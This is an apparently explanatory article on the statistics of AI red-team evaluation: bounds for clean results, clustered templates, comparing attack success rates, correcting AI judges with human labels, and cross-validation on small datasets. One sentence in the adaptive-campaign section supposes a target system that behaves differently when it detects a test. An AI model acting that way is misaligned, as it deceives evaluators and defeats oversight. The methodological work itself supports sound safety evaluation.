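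For 0 successes in 240 independent rows, the exact bound is 1.2%. But if each template counts as a single observation, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. (These bounds are one-sided. The Clopper–Pearson interval in the table above allows for error on both sides, which makes its upper limit slightly higher.)

The team can't tell from its own results which bound is closer to the truth. Those results are all zeros, so the team can't use them to estimate the intraclass correlation, ρ. It needs a value from earlier exercises, ideally ones that measured equally rare failures.

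Even with a value for ρ, the team shouldn't put the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which every template has its own success rate and these rates follow a Beta distribution. For 12 templates with 20 attempts each and no successes, that model gives these upper bounds on the average rate:

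| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 22% |

At ρ = 0.2 the effective sample size is 50, for which the exact formula would give 5.8% instead of 3.3%. The beta-binomial result depends on template rates following a Beta distribution, which 12 templates with no successes can't confirm.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

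Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's opinion. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the AI system produces harmful output at some rate p, or it does so at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. For AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.073 with rates of 1% and 0.5%, so a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result barely changes the odds. For the invented dataset at rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would divide the odds by a little over 3 if the rows were independent, but by only 1.06 if each template counted once.

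The number of prompts required grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Rates compared | Clean prompts for a tenfold change in odds | For a hundredfold change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Someone who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs evidence that shifts those odds a hundredfold. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so it could provide this evidence for harms that occur 1% of the time but not 0.1% of the time.

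Kaur argues on this basis that calling safety benchmarks worthless is an overreaction, and that at high enough harm rates a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. If 520 prompts are used to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the lower rate, because 520 prompts should produce about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure instead favours the higher rate, by a factor of 1.5. One reproduced failure shows that the AI system can produce the harm, unless the judge was mistaken, while a clean result provides almost no evidence about whether it can.

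The figures above follow from the formulas. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumed, because developers publish few real ones. The calculation can show how many prompts a given claim would require, but not whether a particular AI system's harm rate is 1% or 0.01%.

### How many prompts it takes to detect an improvement

Showing that a rate has fallen usually takes far more data than putting a limit on it. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. To compare rates p₁ and p₂, each of the two groups of prompts (or "arms") needs approximately

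n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or 3,679 prompts per arm, which matches Kaur's figure. A two-sided test, which would also detect a rise, needs 4,670. In Kaur's simulations of the same fall, the eight suites had between 15% and 59% power, so a real halving of the harm rate would go undetected 41% to 85% of the time.

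Detecting a halving in a harm's rate takes fewer prompts when the harm is more frequent. The formula gives about 430 prompts per arm for a fall from 8% to 4%, and about 200 for a two-sided test of a fall from 20% to 10%. If the team in the invented exercise writes new templates for each test, the design effect of 4.8 raises the second figure to roughly 950 prompts per arm, drawn from 48 templates, so 240 prompts before a fix and 240 after it would be too few. Using the same prompts before and after would lower the requirement.

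Small gaps between AI systems are hard to confirm even on large tests. In *evalci*, a paper describing a software package for this kind of analysis, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores of nine AI systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks, all of 1.3 points or less, were not statistically significant after correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. A paired analysis, which compares systems question by question, might have confirmed some of those three gaps, but only total scores were available.

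### An adaptive campaign is one trial

Human red-teamers usually read each response and adjust their next attempt, rather than work through a fixed list. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts this way has run one trial, because every attempt depends on the ones before it. A second trial would need a different person who shares no information with the first. In the exercise described earlier, 183 people spent thousands of hours attacking one system's defences. By this rule, its sample size is closer to 183 than to the number of messages they sent, and smaller still if they exchanged ideas.

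A single red-team campaign can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a campaign would succeed against an unsafe AI system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe rather than acceptable fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence that a system's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against an acceptable system 85% of the time, a failure changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five failures provide less evidence than one failure did in the first example.

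Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the argument. To measure the first, a team would have to run its campaign against a system known to be unsafe. The second is harder to estimate. If the target system behaves differently when it detects a test, a campaign that works well on the known unsafe system may still miss the problem in the target.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

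These calculations account only for random error. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail because the two rates measure different things. They compare this to a clinical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. A larger trial would estimate the misleading difference more precisely, but it would not make the comparison valid.

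To avoid this, Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a team first define the quantity it wants to estimate. The definition has to specify what counts as harmful output, what population of harmful requests the test is about, the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources, and how the results of individual attempts determine whether an attack succeeded. Two rates are comparable if these definitions make the comparison meaningful, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate accurately measures the quantity defined, which is measurement validity.

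#### The counting rule

Counting a request as a success if any of many tries works raises the success rate, as in the earlier comparison of 392 tries with one. No simple formula gives the size of the increase, because it depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose single tries succeed 1% of the time on average. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, about 39% of requests will succeed at least once in 50 tries. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the rate after 50 tries is still 1%.

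Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with 100 requests, in which they varied how randomly the AI system chose its words. The success rate for single tries stayed around 20% at most settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries increased with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another test, they sent the 160 published prompts mentioned earlier, unaltered, to the AI system Llama 2 7B Chat, and 83% succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best specialised method in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same system, also with about 50 tries, although that study used a slightly different judge. Much of that method's apparent strength may have come from the number of tries.

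Published results don't always include enough detail to work out the counting rule. In Kaur's example, from the 2023 documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, the developers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases of harmful output. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that produced harmful output is 0.3% to 3.1%. But users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from these numbers. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, that rate could be anywhere from 4 in 1,640 to 20 in 1,640.

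#### The population of prompts

The prompts also have to represent the requests the conclusion is about. In the study that supplied the 160 prompts, between 31% and 52% of them "succeeded" without any attack, depending on the AI system, and in some categories more than 80% did. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of these prompts weren't harmful.

Test prompts may also differ from what an AI system encounters in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks. But a test that finds no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts like those tested.

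#### The judge's errors

Rearranging the earlier formula for judge error, with TPR and FPR again the shares of real successes and of failures that the judge flags, gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This recovers the true 50% for the two AI systems with measured rates of 60% and 46%, but only if the team uses each system's own error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other systems. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each AI system and each attack method.

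Their argument applies to comparisons, and they exclude red-teaming that only aims to find examples of failure. The argument still allows for sound comparisons. If one team uses the same prompts, counting rule and conditions for two systems, the main remaining threat to measurement is a judge that makes different errors on each system's responses. The team can check for this by having people label a sample of the responses.

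### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such a sample to correct the overall rate. An AI judge labels a large number of outputs. People label a smaller number, chosen at random from the same source, and the judge labels those as well. The estimate is

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the checked set

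Suppose the judge labels 18% of 2,000 outputs harmful. Humans and the judge then both label another 100 outputs, and the humans' harmful rate is 3 percentage points higher than the judge's. The corrected rate is 18% + 3% = 21%.

The correction removes the judge's average error on outputs like these without requiring separate estimates of TPR and FPR. Its precision depends on how often the judge is wrong. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which can be written as

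variance = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (θ − p)²]/m

where p is the judge's rate, θ is the true rate, d is the share of outputs on which the judge and the humans disagree, n is the number of outputs in the large set and m is the number checked. The first part is tiny when n is 2,000, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human checks.

The same 3-point error can come from a fairly good judge or a poor one. A judge that misses six harmful outputs in 100 and wrongly flags three is 3 points too low, and so is one that misses ten and wrongly flags seven. A refinement called PPI++ allows for this by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ:

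corrected rate = human rate on the checked set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the checked set)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight is smaller when the judge's labels are less closely related to the human ones. The table shows 95% margins of error around the 21% estimate, assuming the best weight is known:

| Judge's errors in 100 checks | 100 human labels alone | Original method | PPI++ |
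|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ±8.0 points | ±6.1 | ±5.7 |
| 17 | ±8.0 points | ±8.2 | ±7.1 |

The better judge's 2,000 labels reduce the margin of error about as much as doubling the number of human labels would. With the worse judge, the original method is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ helps only a little.

### When the correction helps little

Recent tests suggest that many judges are closer to the second row of that table, or worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict which of two AI responses people had preferred in 39,716 comparisons, and the predictions were right 68% of the time. If each response wins about half the time, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones is about 0.37. Even unlimited labels from such a judge would help only as much as about 16% more human labels.

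Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other AI systems, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. They gave the methods human labels for only a random 10% of the comparisons and repeated the selection 1,000 times. For some combinations of judge and systems, 90% intervals based on the judge's labels alone never contained the true rate. PPI++ intervals had about the right coverage and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula that uses TPR and FPR gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide because it divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, which was small.

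But a textbook 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision in this test. *No Free Lunch* (2025) helps explain why. A team has to estimate the best weight from the same few human labels, which adds error. The paper proves that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the human and judge labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human labels. For normally distributed data with n human labels, the threshold is 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.15 for 49 labels and 0.10 for 100. This is only a rough guide here, because yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed. For Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B, both judges had a correlation of about 0.14.

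Comparing two AI systems can produce larger errors. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both systems' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate true labels for each system, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true gap of 4.8.

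In mathematics the two systems were almost equal, and the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ gave a gap of 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR minus its FPR for each system, with an interval, and making weaker claims when this difference is small or varies between systems. The mathematics result shows that a shared correction can be wrong even when the judge passes this check.

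To plan for these limits, a team can use the method in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) for calculating how many human labels a study needs alongside AI ones. The paper accepts AI labels as a substitute for human ones when the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference also assumes independent or otherwise fixed sampling. Red-team rows come in clusters, and the judge's mistakes may too, since a template that produces one confusing response will probably produce more. In the example with nine errors in 100 checks, the correction of 3 points has a standard error of 3.0 points if the checks are independent. If all 100 came from five templates and the judge's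 errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 6.5 points. A team with 100 human labels should therefore spread them over as many templates as it can.

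## How well does cross-validation work with few samples?

A team with a small dataset has to estimate a predictor's accuracy from the same rows it needs for fitting the predictor. The usual solution is cross-validation, in which the team repeatedly fits the predictor to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The resulting accuracy estimate is often less precise than it looks, and it can be badly wrong if the team used the test rows to make any choice about the predictor.

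Everything below assumes independent rows. Related rows need grouped cross-validation, which keeps each cluster of related rows together in either the training set or the test set.

As an example, take a red team with 60 attacks, each written by a different person for a different request. Half of them succeeded, so a predictor that guesses at random is right 50% of the time. (In the invented dataset with a 20% success rate, a predictor that always forecasts failure is right 80% of the time, so 80% would be the figure to beat.)

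### Ways of dividing the rows

In the simplest design, a held-out split, the team sets aside 12 of the 60 rows at random, fits the predictor to the other 48, and counts how many of the 12 it predicts correctly. If the true accuracy is 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/12), or 12.5 percentage points, so the test can barely distinguish a useful predictor from guessing.

In k-fold cross-validation, every row serves as a test row once:

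1. Divide the rows at random into k groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, fit the predictor to the other folds and record its error on each row of the fold set aside.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds in turn.
4. Average the errors over all the rows.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is k-fold cross-validation with one row per fold. Repeated cross-validation runs k-fold several times with different random folds and averages the results.

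| Design, with 60 rows | Rows in each training set | Rows tested | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out split (80/20) | 48 | 12 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 54 | 60 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| 10-fold, repeated 20 times | 54 | 60, each 20 times | 200 |

All of these designs test predictors fitted to fewer rows than the team has. Such predictors are usually worse, so the estimates slightly overstate the error of the predictor the team will eventually fit to all 60 rows. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) measured this bias in a simulation with 100 rows and 20 inputs. Predictors fitted to all 100 rows had an average error of 28.7%. The 10-fold estimate averaged 30.4%, and the estimate from an 80/20 split averaged 33.3%.

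Leave-one-out has almost none of this bias, but it isn't always the most precise design. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports simulations with 100 rows in which 90% of leave-one-out estimates fell within about 10.3 points of the true accuracy. Averaging over 50 random splits, each with 20% of the rows held out, reduced this to 8.1 points. Repeated splitting averages out the variation from how the rows are divided, but not from which rows the team collected, so the benefit of adding splits soon levels off.

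Leave-one-out can also give misleading results on balanced data. With 30 successes and 30 failures, a predictor that ignores the inputs and forecasts whichever outcome is more common in its training set is wrong all 60 times. When the team leaves out a success, 29 successes and 30 failures remain, so the predictor forecasts failure, and the reverse happens when the team leaves out a failure. On new attacks, the same predictor would be right half the time. Stratified folds, which each contain the same mix of outcomes as the full dataset, avoid this problem. For 60 rows, five or ten stratified folds with several repeats are a reasonable default.

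### What the average over folds estimates

A team that has fitted a predictor wants to know how often that predictor will be wrong, but each fold of cross-validation tests a different predictor, fitted to fewer rows. Bates and colleagues distinguish the error of the team's own predictor from the average error of the predictors that the same method would produce from many datasets of the same size. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average more accurately than it estimates the error of the team's own predictor.

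The proof relies on the standard fact that, in linear regression with given inputs, the residuals are statistically independent of the fitted coefficients. The cross-validation result depends only on the residuals, while the predictor's true error depends only on its coefficients. If noise in the outcomes produced bad coefficients, the cross-validation result would not show it. The team could learn just as much about its predictor's error from cross-validation on another dataset with the same inputs and new outcomes.

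For other predictors the separation is less complete. Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the predictor's true error in simulations of logistic regression, and a weak one with regularisation. A cross-validated accuracy of 70% is still best understood as a measure of the fitting method. To test one finished predictor, such as a filter about to go into use, a team needs rows that were not used to fit it, and must not refit the predictor afterwards.

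### Why error bars from the folds are too short

A common error bar is the standard deviation of the row errors divided by √n. This formula assumes that the errors are independent, but cross-validation makes them dependent even when the rows are independent. If 60 rows are split into ten folds, any two training sets of 54 rows have 48 rows in common. Each row also helps train the nine predictors that aren't tested on it, so one unusual row can change the errors on many others.

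Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of the average error into three parts. For n rows in folds of m rows each, it is

variance = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

Here σ² is the variance of a single row's error, ω is the covariance between the errors of two rows in the same fold, which share a predictor, and γ is the covariance between the errors of two rows in different folds. The usual error bar includes only the σ² term. With 60 rows in ten folds, γ is multiplied by 54/60 and σ² by only 1/60, so even a very small γ matters.

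If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the formula becomes (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)r]. This is the design effect again, with the whole dataset as a single cluster. For a predictor with 75% accuracy on 60 rows, a correlation of 0.02 raises the standard error from 5.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

The comparison with a single cluster also suggests why the team can't estimate the missing parts from its results. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula applied to the errors from one round of cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every possible distribution of data. They first rule out any formula that isn't built from products of pairs of errors. If μ is the expected error, these products have only three possible expected values:

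- σ² + μ² for a row's error multiplied by itself
- ω + μ² for two rows in the same fold
- γ + μ² for two rows in different folds

To reproduce the variance, a formula must give these three products total weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. Those weights add up to 1, which leaves an unwanted μ². The μ² cancels only if the weights add up to 0, so no formula can both reproduce the variance and remove the μ². Leave-one-out has the same problem. Repeating the procedure with new folds doesn't solve it, because the new folds contain the same rows.

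The missing parts can be large. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated linear regression with 30 inputs and found that γ contributed a substantial part of the variance in small samples. When 5% of the rows were outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 rows per input. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 rows with 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. By the formula above, an average correlation of less than 0.02 between row errors is enough to cause this.

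Varoquaux studied small-sample cross-validation in brain imaging, where datasets are about as small as in red-teaming, with a median of 89 samples across 642 studies. He generated data with two balanced classes, fitted a simple linear classifier with about 75% accuracy, and compared each cross-validation result with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new samples. The table shows the margin that contained about 90% of the differences between the two, and the margin that the usual formula gave, both in percentage points.

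| Rows | Leave-one-out, actual | Leave-one-out, by formula | 50 random splits, actual | 50 random splits, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

The random splits gave the better estimate but by far the worse error bar. The formula for the error bar treats the 50 splits as 50 separate tests, so a team could make the bar as short as it liked by running more splits on the same data.

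Varoquaux suggests using rounded margins of ±15, ±10, ±6 and ±3 points for these four sample sizes instead, and warns that the real errors may be larger with correlated rows or unstable predictors. Better methods of fitting the predictor can't remove all of this error, because even a fixed predictor with 75% accuracy has a margin of ±7 points from the random sampling of 100 test rows. This sampling variation accounts for a little under half of the variance of the leave-one-out results at that size, and about three-quarters of the variance with random splits.

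### Intervals that allow for the overlap

Bates and colleagues work around the impossibility result by running cross-validation many times on parts of the data. They set one fold aside and use cross-validation on the remaining rows to estimate the error. Then they fit a predictor to the same rows and measure its error on the fold set aside. The squared difference between the two error figures reflects both the inaccuracy of cross-validation and the noise from testing on a small fold. This noise is easy to estimate because a fixed predictor's errors on held-out rows are independent. They subtract it and average the results over many random divisions of the data to estimate how inaccurate cross-validation is.

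Bates and colleagues call their method "nested cross-validation", but it is different from the procedure for choosing a predictor that usually has this name. In their simulation with 90 rows and 1,000 inputs, it reduced the share of intervals that missed the true error from 28% to 13%, against a target of 10%. The ordinary intervals did slightly better here than in the 31% example because they used a transformation suited to yes-or-no errors. The improved intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. One round with ten folds takes 100 fits, and the method needs many rounds. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this heavy computation for one family of predictors.

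Other recent theory relies on large samples. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) presents central limit theorems for cross-validation, which can justify intervals that become accurate as the number of rows grows. They require a stable fitting method, meaning roughly that changing one row has little effect on the predictor. The theorems concern the average error of the predictors fitted in the folds, or the expected value of that average, not the error of a predictor fitted to all the rows. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) describes a 2020 result of this kind that provides asymptotically exact intervals.

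These theorems don't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet, who allowed for any distribution and any sample size. But Bates and colleagues caution that it isn't clear how the large-sample results relate to small samples, where the stability condition may fail. A team with 60 rows should treat an interval based on these theorems as a lower limit on its uncertainty.

### The best of 20 useless predictors

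So far the team has tested only one fitting method. Researchers often try many and report the one with the best score, which introduces selection bias.

Suppose the team tries 20 predictors that are no better than a coin toss. Each has an expected score of 50% on the 60 rows, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/60), or 6.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best predictor will score about 62% on average. Getting 37 or more of the 60 rows right would usually count as statistically significant. A single useless predictor has a 4.6% chance of doing this, but the best of 20 has a 61% chance.

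The inflation shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. The best of 20 candidates would score about 56% on 240 rows and 53% on 1,000. The inflation is also smaller when the candidates are similar, such as 20 slightly different settings of one regression, because their scores rise and fall together.

Varoquaux demonstrated this with real brain scans. He reversed the labels in every other scanning session, so that the scans could no longer predict them, and then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the highest was 71% with only four. Scans from the same session are correlated, which probably made the scores vary more than they would with independent samples.

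Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the selection bias that comes from choosing a classifier's settings by cross-validation. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 rows, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random inputs unrelated to the class, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. For each dataset, they chose the settings that gave the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method that assigns a row to the class whose average it most resembles and has a setting for how many inputs count. It averaged 41.7% for a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They had correctly selected the support vector machine's inputs afresh for each fold, so its bias of about 8 points came entirely from tuning two numbers.

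### Which step causes the bias?

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, report that k-fold cross-validation is biased even with 1,000 rows. Their result applies to a specific "k-fold" design, in which they used all the rows to select inputs and tune the classifier before dividing the rows into folds. The test rows had therefore already influenced the predictor.

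They generated between 20 and 1,000 rows with 50 random inputs, selected the most promising inputs and tried to predict a class that had nothing to do with them. They compared five designs, two of which did only one of the two steps properly:

| Inputs selected on | Settings tuned on | Result on random data |
|---|---|---|
| all rows | all rows | well above 50%, still visible at 1,000 rows |
| all rows | training rows only | above 50% at every sample size |
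| training rows only | all rows | close to 50%, with a small bias for one of two classifiers |
| training rows only | training rows only | about 50% at every size |

The fifth design, a single held-out split, also gave about 50%. Selecting inputs on all the rows therefore caused most of the bias. Among 50 useless inputs, a few will match the outcomes fairly well by luck. If the team selects those inputs using the full dataset, the inputs will also tend to match the outcomes in the test rows, because the team used those rows to select them.

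The same error can hide how hard a real problem is. When Vabalas and colleagues made ten of the 50 inputs informative, the faulty design often gave perfect scores with fewer than 60 rows. The properly separated designs gave lower scores that rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% near 700 rows.

A red team makes this mistake if it correlates attack success with 50 prompt features, keeps the ten most strongly correlated, and then cross-validates a predictor that uses those ten. It could keep the ten features and still get a valid estimate by repeating the selection within each training set.

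Tuning a few settings on all the rows usually causes less bias. Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured this bias for a classifier with two settings on 13 benchmark datasets in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Tuning before cross-validation made the error look lower on all 13, but the median difference was only 0.2 points and the largest was 1.2. The datasets had 140 to 1,300 training rows and at most 60 inputs, which may explain why the bias was so much smaller than in Varma and Simon's experiment.

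Cawley and Talbot also show that selection can make the predictor itself worse. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 rows and tuned a classifier on each, step by step, to reduce its cross-validated error. That error fell throughout, but the true error fell on average for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further tuning fitted quirks of the 64 rows.

They saw the same effect on the benchmark datasets when they gave a classifier more settings to tune. One version had a single sensitivity setting for all inputs, and the other had one for each input. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training rows and 13 inputs, the version with more settings did better on the cross-validation criterion used for tuning, but its error on new rows was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version. The version with more settings was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets, although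 it could in principle always match the simpler one.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes selection bias by treating every choice as part of fitting the predictor. The team first lists its candidates. Each one is a complete recipe, including how to select inputs, which type of predictor to fit and which settings to use. Then it follows these steps:

1. Divide the rows into outer folds and set one aside.
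2. On the remaining rows only, run an ordinary cross-validation of every candidate. If a candidate selects inputs, repeat the selection in each inner training set.
3. Take the candidate with the lowest error in step 2 and fit it to all the rows outside the outer fold.
4. Test the result on the outer fold and record the errors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each outer fold and average the errors over all rows.
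6. To produce the final predictor, apply steps 2 and 3 once to the whole dataset.

The average in step 5 estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the choice among candidates. If the chosen candidate differs between outer folds, that is a sign that the dataset is too small to settle the choice.

With 20 candidates, ten outer folds and five inner folds, the procedure takes 10 × (20 × 5 + 1), or 1,010 fits. For a regression on 60 rows, the computing time is trivial. The smaller training sets are a more serious problem. Each outer training set has 54 rows, and each inner one has only about 43. The team therefore chooses the candidate that works best with about 43 rows, which may be simpler than the best one for 60.

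In Varma and Simon's experiment, the nested estimate of error for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2% on random data, where the true error was 50%. On data with a real difference between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine averaged 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to training on 39 rows instead of 40. But a smaller training set can't raise the true error above 50% on random data. The first gap is more likely due to the quirk of leave-one-out described earlier, because each outer fold was a single row from balanced classes.

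Nested cross-validation removes the bias from selection but doesn't make the estimate more precise. With 100 rows, the margin of error is still about ±10 points. If the team runs several nested procedures and reports the best result, the bias returns.

### Testing against chance

A permutation test checks whether a predictor's score could be luck. The team shuffles the 60 outcomes among the rows at random, which breaks any link between inputs and outcomes. It reruns the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including any selection and tuning, and records the score. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is

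p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / 1,000

This test accounts for selection if the team repeats the selection in every shuffled run. For the best of 20 useless predictors, a score of 62% would have a p-value of roughly 0.6, because the best of 20 does that well on most shuffled datasets. If the team tested only the winning predictor on the shuffled data, it would get a p-value of around 0.05 and might wrongly conclude that the predictor works. The test also assumes that the rows are independent, since shuffling single rows breaks up any clusters.

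Varoquaux recommends permutation tests as a good safeguard, but his rough literature search suggested that only about 15% of studies that decode brain scans used one. With a small dataset, the test can easily miss a modest effect. A predictor fixed in advance with a true accuracy of 60% would reach the required 37 correct rows out of 60 only about 45% of the time, compared with about 94% for a predictor with a true accuracy of 70%. Even a low p-value is evidence only that accuracy is above chance. With enough rows, a predictor with 55% accuracy would pass the test, but it might still be useless as a filter.

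### Is it better to fix the predictor in advance?

Instead of nested tuning, the team can choose one simple predictor before looking at the outcomes. For example, it could fit a logistic regression with a preset penalty and three inputs that appeared important in earlier research. Ordinary cross-validation then has no selection bias, and the team can fit the predictor on all 60 rows without also using them to compare candidates.

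Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on how well the data can identify the better candidate. Suppose two predictors give different answers on an average of 12 of the 60 rows, and one is truly 5 percentage points more accurate. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points, even without the extra variance from overlapping training sets, so cross-validation will pick the better one about 80% of the time. A researcher who could pick it equally often from prior knowledge gains nothing from the comparison. If there are 20 candidates and they differ by only a point or two, which one cross-validation picks is mostly luck.

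Prior knowledge can also be wrong. If the three chosen inputs have little to do with success, the fixed predictor will perform poorly, and cross-validation will show only this failure. Nested tuning is more useful when the candidates are likely to differ a lot and nobody knows which is best, or when the team has several hundred rows.

For very small datasets, Cawley and Talbot recommend avoiding selection. They prefer a fully Bayesian approach, which averages over the plausible settings instead of choosing one. They also suggest ensembles such as random forests, which average many decision trees and can work without much tuning, though they note that building expert knowledge into them is often harder. With around 60 rows, a fixed predictor or an average of this kind is usually better. If the team compares candidates, it should keep the list short, write it down before looking at the outcomes,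 and report the nested score.

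## How should related samples be divided between training and testing?

Cross-validation gives a sound score only if the test rows are unrelated to the training rows. The 240 rows in the invented red-team dataset are related because they come from only 12 templates. If the team divides the rows into ten random folds, the training set for any test row will contain, on average, 17 of the other 19 rows from its template.

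A predictor can use those 17 rows to score well without learning anything about why attacks succeed. For example, it could identify the template from the prompt's opening words and forecast the success rate of that template's training rows. In leave-one-out cross-validation, this lookup predictor has a mean squared error of 0.139. A predictor that ignores the inputs and always forecasts the overall success rate has an error of 0.161, so the team might conclude it has found a useful pattern. But the lookup predictor has no past results for a thirteenth template, so it too can only forecast the overall rate. When the team leaves out one whole template at a time, both predictors have an error of 0.167.

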